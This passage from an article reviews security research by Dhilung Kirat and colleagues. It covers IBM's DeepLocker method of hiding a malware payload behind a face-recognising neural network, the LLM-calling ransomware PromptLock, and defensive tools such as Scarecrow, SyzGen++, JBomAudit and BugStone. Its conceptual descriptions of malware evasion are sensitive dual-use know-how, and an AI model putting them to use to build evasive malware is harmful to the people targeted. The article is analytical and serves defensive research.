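BAYWATCH would have been little use against DeepLocker. Defenders can often detect malware when it contacts a server to fetch its payload, but DeepLocker already carries its payload and has no need to contact a server before it activates. The team had therefore demonstrated a way to evade its own network defences as well as Kirat's earlier sandboxes.

Stoecklin's main practical suggestion was to monitor how an application behaves across many users' devices and raise an alarm when it does something unexpected. In the demonstration, such a system would probably have detected nothing unusual while the program was only using the camera. It might have detected the attack once the program began to encrypt documents, which video-conferencing software has no reason to do. That may be too late for the intended victim unless the alarm also stops the program, but the alarm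 would lead analysts to a computer on which the payload had unlocked.

The other suggestions were more general. Stoecklin called for more AI in detection tools, more automation to help security teams, and less reliance on fixed rules, which AI-powered attacks could learn to evade. Stoecklin also recommended deceiving the malware, an approach IBM was already researching.

### Objections

Journalists covering the talk mostly accepted that DeepLocker was new. SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology* suggested that if Stuxnet had used the method, it would almost certainly never have escaped or been reverse-engineered. The claim about escaping is doubtful, because encrypting a payload does not stop a worm from spreading, and analysts can notice a worm by how it spreads even if they cannot tell what it is for.

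The idea of a payload that stays locked until some condition holds also predated DeepLocker. Stuxnet had a specific target, and Kirat's 2014 BareCloud paper had described malware that encrypts its payload without storing the key. DeepLocker's contribution was to combine the two and use a neural network to recognise the target. A face never looks exactly the same to a camera twice, so a check for an exact match would fail, but a neural network can recognise the same person under different conditions.

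Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek there was "absolutely no reason for panic". Kolochenko argued that AI was still far from outperforming human hackers and that existing defences could handle anything it produced. The first argument has little bearing on DeepLocker, because people designed it and the AI only recognised the target. The second would be a serious objection, but Kolochenko did not say which existing defence would find the payload before it unlocked.

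Some IBM specialists later took a calmer view of AI-powered malware. In *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*, Kosinski interviewed several members of X-Force, IBM's threat intelligence and hacking team. The article is undated but probably from 2024, since it places an August 2023 event in "last summer". Ruben Boonen of X-Force had seen no demonstration of AI "enabling something that was not possible without it", though he expected to take the threat more seriously if models kept improving. Taken literally, his remark would include DeepLocker, but he was discussing more recent experiments, such as a program that used ChatGPT to rewrite its own code, and the article never mentions DeepLocker. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone at IBM had changed their mind about the 2018 work.

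Boonen's colleague Golo Mühr argued that malware authors adopt a technology once it is common in ordinary software, and that few applications yet had AI built in. Kirat had told eWEEK six years earlier that many already did. They may have meant different kinds of AI, since Kirat was talking about small models for tasks such as recognition and Mühr mostly about newer generative ones. If Mühr's general rule is right, the spread of AI through ordinary software since then makes AI in malware more likely.

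### AI inside malware since then

In 2025 the security company ESET reported what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, and described it as a work in progress and "not an active threat". On the podcast Threat Talks, the presenters explain that PromptLock calls a language model during the attack to write new scripts, which makes it harder to recognise by matching it against known files. They also point to signs that it was a proof of concept.

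PromptLock uses AI for almost the opposite purpose to DeepLocker. Its language model generates the harmful code during the attack, whereas DeepLocker's payload was complete from the start and its neural network only controlled when the payload was released. A company can watch for programs that call a language model, but this would not catch DeepLocker, which made no such calls.

Candid Wüest, a researcher at the security company xorlab, reviewed the field at Black Hat Europe in late 2025. xorlab's *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, a post based on the talk, distinguishes malware written by AI from malware that uses AI as it runs. It concludes that malware able to adapt itself to every environment and bypass every security control did not yet exist. That conclusion does not rule out much simpler malware such as DeepLocker, which did not need to adapt.

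Whether criminals or governments have used DeepLocker's method is therefore still unknown. PromptLock is not an example of it, and a real case might be hard to recognise. Unless the target appeared while analysts were watching, they would find only an encrypted block of data and a neural network inside a program that otherwise worked normally.

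## Deception, threat hunting and software supply chains, 2020 to 2026

In October 2017, ten months before the DeepLocker talk, IBM applied for a patent on a way to trick evasive malware into switching itself off. Kirat and his six co-inventors later wrote *Scarecrow* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2020), with Kirat as fourth author.

### Scarecrow: disguising ordinary computers as sandboxes

Kirat's doctoral research tried to keep malware from detecting signs of analysis. Scarecrow instead puts those signs on everyday computers, so evasive malware falsely detects analysis and withholds its payload.

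*Deactivating Evasive Malware* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the second of two patents on the idea, explains how it works. The defender first collects the signs that malware looks for, from published malware reports and by comparing analysis environments. Some are easy to install, such as a driver file named VBoxMouse.sys, which indicates a VirtualBox virtual machine. Others require a false answer, as when an untrusted program requests a list of running processes and the operating system intercepts the system call and returns a list that includes a fake analysis tool. For more complicated checks, Scarecrow compares the program's calls with known patterns and changes the answer or the values in memory.

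In tests, Scarecrow deactivated 89.56% of evasive malware samples. It also stopped variants of the ransomware WannaCry and Locky, with little or no effect on common harmless software.

Scarecrow does nothing against malware that does not check for a sandbox, such as DeepLocker. According to the patent, over 80% of malware showed evasive behaviour in late 2015. That figure probably comes from Lastline, the company of Kirat's former supervisors, since the patent cites a Lastline post on malware trends. Maffia and colleagues found about half that share for 2020. At that level, Scarecrow's success rate implies that it would stop a little over a third of all malware, so a company would still need its other defences.

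Malware authors could also drop their checks, but ordinary sandboxes would then work on their programs again. They would do better to look for signs of Scarecrow itself, such as a computer that seems to be two different virtual machines at once.

### Hunting for intruders by testing hypotheses

Threat hunting is the search for attackers who are already inside a network. Security tools usually raise separate alerts, and analysts who handle them one by one can miss the larger attack. In *Evidential Cyber Threat Hunting* (2021), Araujo, Kirat and colleagues proposed a framework that connects the alerts by treating each as a hypothesis to test. Kirat was the second of five authors. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the work.

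The paper gives the example of an attack on a network of ten computers. A detector finds that computer 1 contacts an outside server at regular intervals, the pattern BAYWATCH looked for. Another program searches a knowledge graph, like the one behind Watson for Cyber Security, and produces two hypotheses, that the server belongs to criminals and that computer 1 is infected with the well-known malware Zeus. A security database confirms the first hypothesis and an examination of the computer confirms the second, so the framework stores both as knowledge.

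It then uses that knowledge to check whether Zeus has spread. System logs show that computer 1 accessed files on computers 2 and 7, and further examination finds Zeus on computer 2 but not on computer 7. Finally, the framework compares possible responses by drawbacks such as downtime, analysis time and risk. It isolates computer 2, which is especially valuable, confines the suspicious processes on computer 1 to a sandbox, and strengthens 25 decoys.

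A real investigation would have many possible next steps. The software chooses among them by spreading scores for relevance and "badness" through a graph of the case and following the most promising paths.

The paper is evidence that the framework's design works, but its example is invented, and it does not measure whether the framework helps analysts find more intruders or work faster. Araujo and colleagues wrote that they were still evaluating the framework for use in a large security operations centre.

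Kirat's patents from these years are on similar topics. Patent Leaderboard's *Dhilung Hang Kirat*, an unofficial index, lists 20 US patents issued between September 2018 and April 2024, most on analysing security data. Five inventions, including Scarecrow, appear twice, so the list contains about 15 distinct inventions. A June 2021 entry names Kirat, Jang and Stoecklin as the inventors of "AI-powered cyber data concealment and targeted mission execution". Judging by its title and inventors, this is IBM's patent on the DeepLocker method.

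### SyzGen++: testing deeper into the kernel

In 2024, Kirat's papers began to shift from malware to the software flaws that attackers exploit. Fuzzing can find such flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs until something crashes. Google's fuzzer Syzkaller does this to the kernel, the core of an operating system, by making system calls. Google's continuous testing service, which runs Syzkaller, had reported 5,667 bugs by the time of the SyzGen++ paper.

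Most kernel bugs are in drivers, the parts that operate devices, but a fuzzer's random inputs rarely get far into a driver. Many drivers return a number, called a handle, that later calls must include, and a fuzzer is very unlikely to guess it. The fuzzer Syzkaller therefore relies on experts to describe which calls produce handles and which need them. It had such descriptions for only 60 Linux drivers.

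Chen, Hao and colleagues (2024), with Kirat as the fifth of nine authors, automated this step in *SyzGen++*. They noticed that a call that produces a handle also stores a new object in a table or list, and that a call that needs the handle uses it to find the object there. SyzGen++ explores the compiled driver with symbolic execution, records where calls store and look up objects, and pairs the calls that use the same table or list. To find the handle in the output of the call that produces it, SyzGen++ repeats the call and looks for a number that rises steadily, because drivers usually issue handles in sequence.

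SyzGen++ found 242 of the 277 dependencies that the team had identified by hand in eight Linux drivers, and it reported no false ones. Fuzzing with its descriptions covered, on average, 39% to 71% more code than fuzzing with three other automated tools.

SyzGen++ compares less favourably with human experts, so automation is most useful where no expert has written a description. The paper's headline figure of 245 additional dependencies comes from a comparison with tools that need recordings of a driver in use, which did not exist for these drivers. Compared with Syzkaller's handwritten descriptions, SyzGen++ found only four new dependencies. It covered more code than the handwritten descriptions in four of the eight drivers, but only about a sixth as much in a driver for file systems.

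The bugs support this. In a month of fuzzing Linux 6.2, the team found ten previously unknown bugs, six of which received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Six of the ten were in drivers for which Syzkaller had no descriptions. The conference's reviewers objected that the new method for dependencies had played no part in finding half of the bugs.

One that did was in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. To trigger it, a program creates a virtual machine, requests a handle for its statistics, deletes the machine, and then reads the statistics. This makes the kernel use memory it has already released. Syzkaller's description of KVM was 893 lines long but missed the link between requesting the handle and reading from it.

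*SyzSpec* (2025), a later paper from the University of California, Riverside, names SyzGen++ as one of two notable tools that apply symbolic execution to this problem.

### JBomAudit: checking the list of components

Developers build most programs partly from components that other people wrote. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, lists those components. When someone discovers a flaw in one, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its programs are affected. A US executive order of May 2021 called for developers to provide SBOMs, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration then issued minimum requirements for them. An SBOM has to be accurate, complete and correctly formatted.

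Xiao, Kirat and four colleagues (2025), in *JBomAudit*, tested whether SBOMs for Java software meet these requirements. Developers write an SBOM's source files by hand and may forget to update them, so JBomAudit examines the compiled program. It extracts the name of every piece of outside code the program uses, then uses a database built from more than 600,000 packages to find which library supplies each piece. It does the same for those libraries, which gives two levels of dependencies to compare with the SBOM.

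Three Java experts spent over 100 hours finding the true dependencies of 30 projects. JBomAudit detected missing dependencies with 91.7% precision and 92.3% recall. For dependencies that the SBOM listed wrongly, precision was 78.5% and recall was 81.3%. Wrongly listed dependencies are harder to detect because the tool must establish that a program never uses a library, and Java programs can choose libraries while running.

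The team then checked 25,882 SBOMs that developers had published:

- 7,907 (31%) omitted at least one library that the program used directly.
- 23,362 (90%) omitted at least one library at the second level.
- 19,404 (75%) listed at least one direct dependency that the program did not use.

Omissions are more dangerous. About one SBOM in seven left out a library with a known vulnerability. For example, the SBOM of one Apache database driver omitted the logging library logback, so a standard security tool that relied on it missed a serious flaw in logback and 20 more in the libraries that logback uses.

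The 75% figure is less serious than it sounds, because nearly 83% of the wrongly listed dependencies were libraries that the program's runtime environment supplies. These libraries do not belong in the SBOM under the paper's reading of the rules, but a company that runs the program may still need to know about their flaws.

Two plug-ins produced 99.9% of the SBOMs, and each relies on a single project file. If a developer forgets to declare a library in that file, the plug-in leaves it out of the SBOM. This accounts for much of the problem, since 77% of the direct dependencies missing from the SBOMs were also missing from the project file.

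JBomAudit has trouble with libraries that a program selects at runtime and libraries that are not public. It marked 95,835 results as undetermined, and the team left them out of the totals. Xiao and colleagues reported errors to 13 projects. Seven acknowledged them, and six had corrected their SBOMs by publication. Xiao and Kirat also presented the tool to developers at the Open Source Summit North America in *Trust but Verify* (2025). *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) examined how closely SBOM tools follow the standards for the documents they produce.

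### BugStone: using one bug to find others

Programmers often make the same mistake in many places. One routine in the Linux kernel sets up a queue of tasks but can fail when memory runs short, so any code that uses it must check that the queue exists, or the kernel may crash. Developers had fixed this omission 16 times, and four of those fixes span 2016 to 2023. Each public fix also gives attackers a pattern to look for in the rest of the code.

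*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced BugStone, which uses a language model to find the remaining cases. Kirat was the third of the paper's six authors, who also included Jang.

BugStone starts with a single fix, removes clutter such as email headers, and adds the whole function around the changed lines. A language model turns this into a short rule, in this case that the routine may fail and that code must check its result. An ordinary program then lists every place in the kernel that uses the routine. The language model checks each place, along with the surrounding function, against the rule, and people review whatever it flags. In the example, BugStone found 197 places and flagged 10. Reviewers confirmed four violations, three of which were the same kind of bug as the original.

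To test the method, the team collected 850 kernel fixes by researchers who had published earlier studies of Linux bugs, and grouped the fixes into 80 patterns. The team used one fix from each pattern to supply the rule and tested the models on the other 770. The models judged the code before and after each fix, and scored a point only if they called the first version faulty and the second correct. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows the results for three of the six models.

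| What the model received with the code | GPT-4.1 nano | Llama 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 17.3% | 37.3% |
| An example fix | 50.9% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| A rule written by an expert | 67.7% | 72.8% | 79.9% |
| A rule written by the model | 70.1% | 79.1% | 83.1% |
| The model's rule and the example fix | 57.5% | 77.0% | 84.1% |

Two of these models did worse than chance without a hint. A short rule helped more than the fix it came from, probably because the fix contained a lot of irrelevant code. The rule also cost less to process. The team chose Llama 4 for the full search because it was nearly as accurate as o4-mini and much cheaper. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model would probably do better.

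The team then applied 135 rules to the Linux kernel. Most required code either to check whether a routine failed or to release a resource when a later step fails. BugStone examined 148,664 pieces of code and flagged 22,568. Reviewers checked a random 400 of these and confirmed 246 (61.5%) as violations. If that rate holds for the rest, BugStone found about 13,900 violations, give or take 1,100.

That precision is far below the 92.2% that Llama 4 achieved in the test, but the model probably performed about as well as before. By a rough calculation, it wrongly flagged about 7% of the sound code in both cases. Precision was probably lower in the kernel search because perhaps nine-tenths of the code there was sound, compared with half in the test.

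Some false alarms occurred because the model misread the order of events. For instance, it reported that code had failed to release memory at a point before the code had requested any. It also confused functions with similar names. In other cases the code did break the rule but caused no harm, because another function cleaned up afterwards. BugStone could not detect this because it examines one function at a time.

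The 246 confirmed cases are also not all security holes. They include 22 that could make the kernel use an invalid memory address, 80 leaks of memory or other resources, and 85 errors in the type of a number. The other 59 are problems such as slow code. Reviewers judged the cases by reading the code, and an attacker may have no way to reach some of them. Kernel maintainers said they had left out certain checks on purpose, because a failure during start-up was unlikely and would only make the module exit. The paper's conclusion describes all 246 as "previously unreported", which is doubtful, since the reviewers also found several bugs that developers had already discussed but not fixed.

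BugStone would have missed the KVM bug that SyzGen++ found, because that bug arises from a sequence of separate calls. Reviewing all 22,568 of BugStone's results would also take one person about two years, at ten minutes each. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that they could overwhelm the kernel's maintainers, and were building a tool to recheck the results and search old discussions for bugs already reported. They did not say how many of the bugs had been fixed.

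Language models have since become less dependent on starting from a known bug. According to *AnyPoC* (2026), agents can now explore large programs by themselves and have found hundreds of bugs. Checking the results is still a bottleneck because a language model's report can be convincing but wrong, whereas a crash found by a fuzzer is good evidence of a bug. AnyPoC therefore generates a test for each reported bug to show that it is real.
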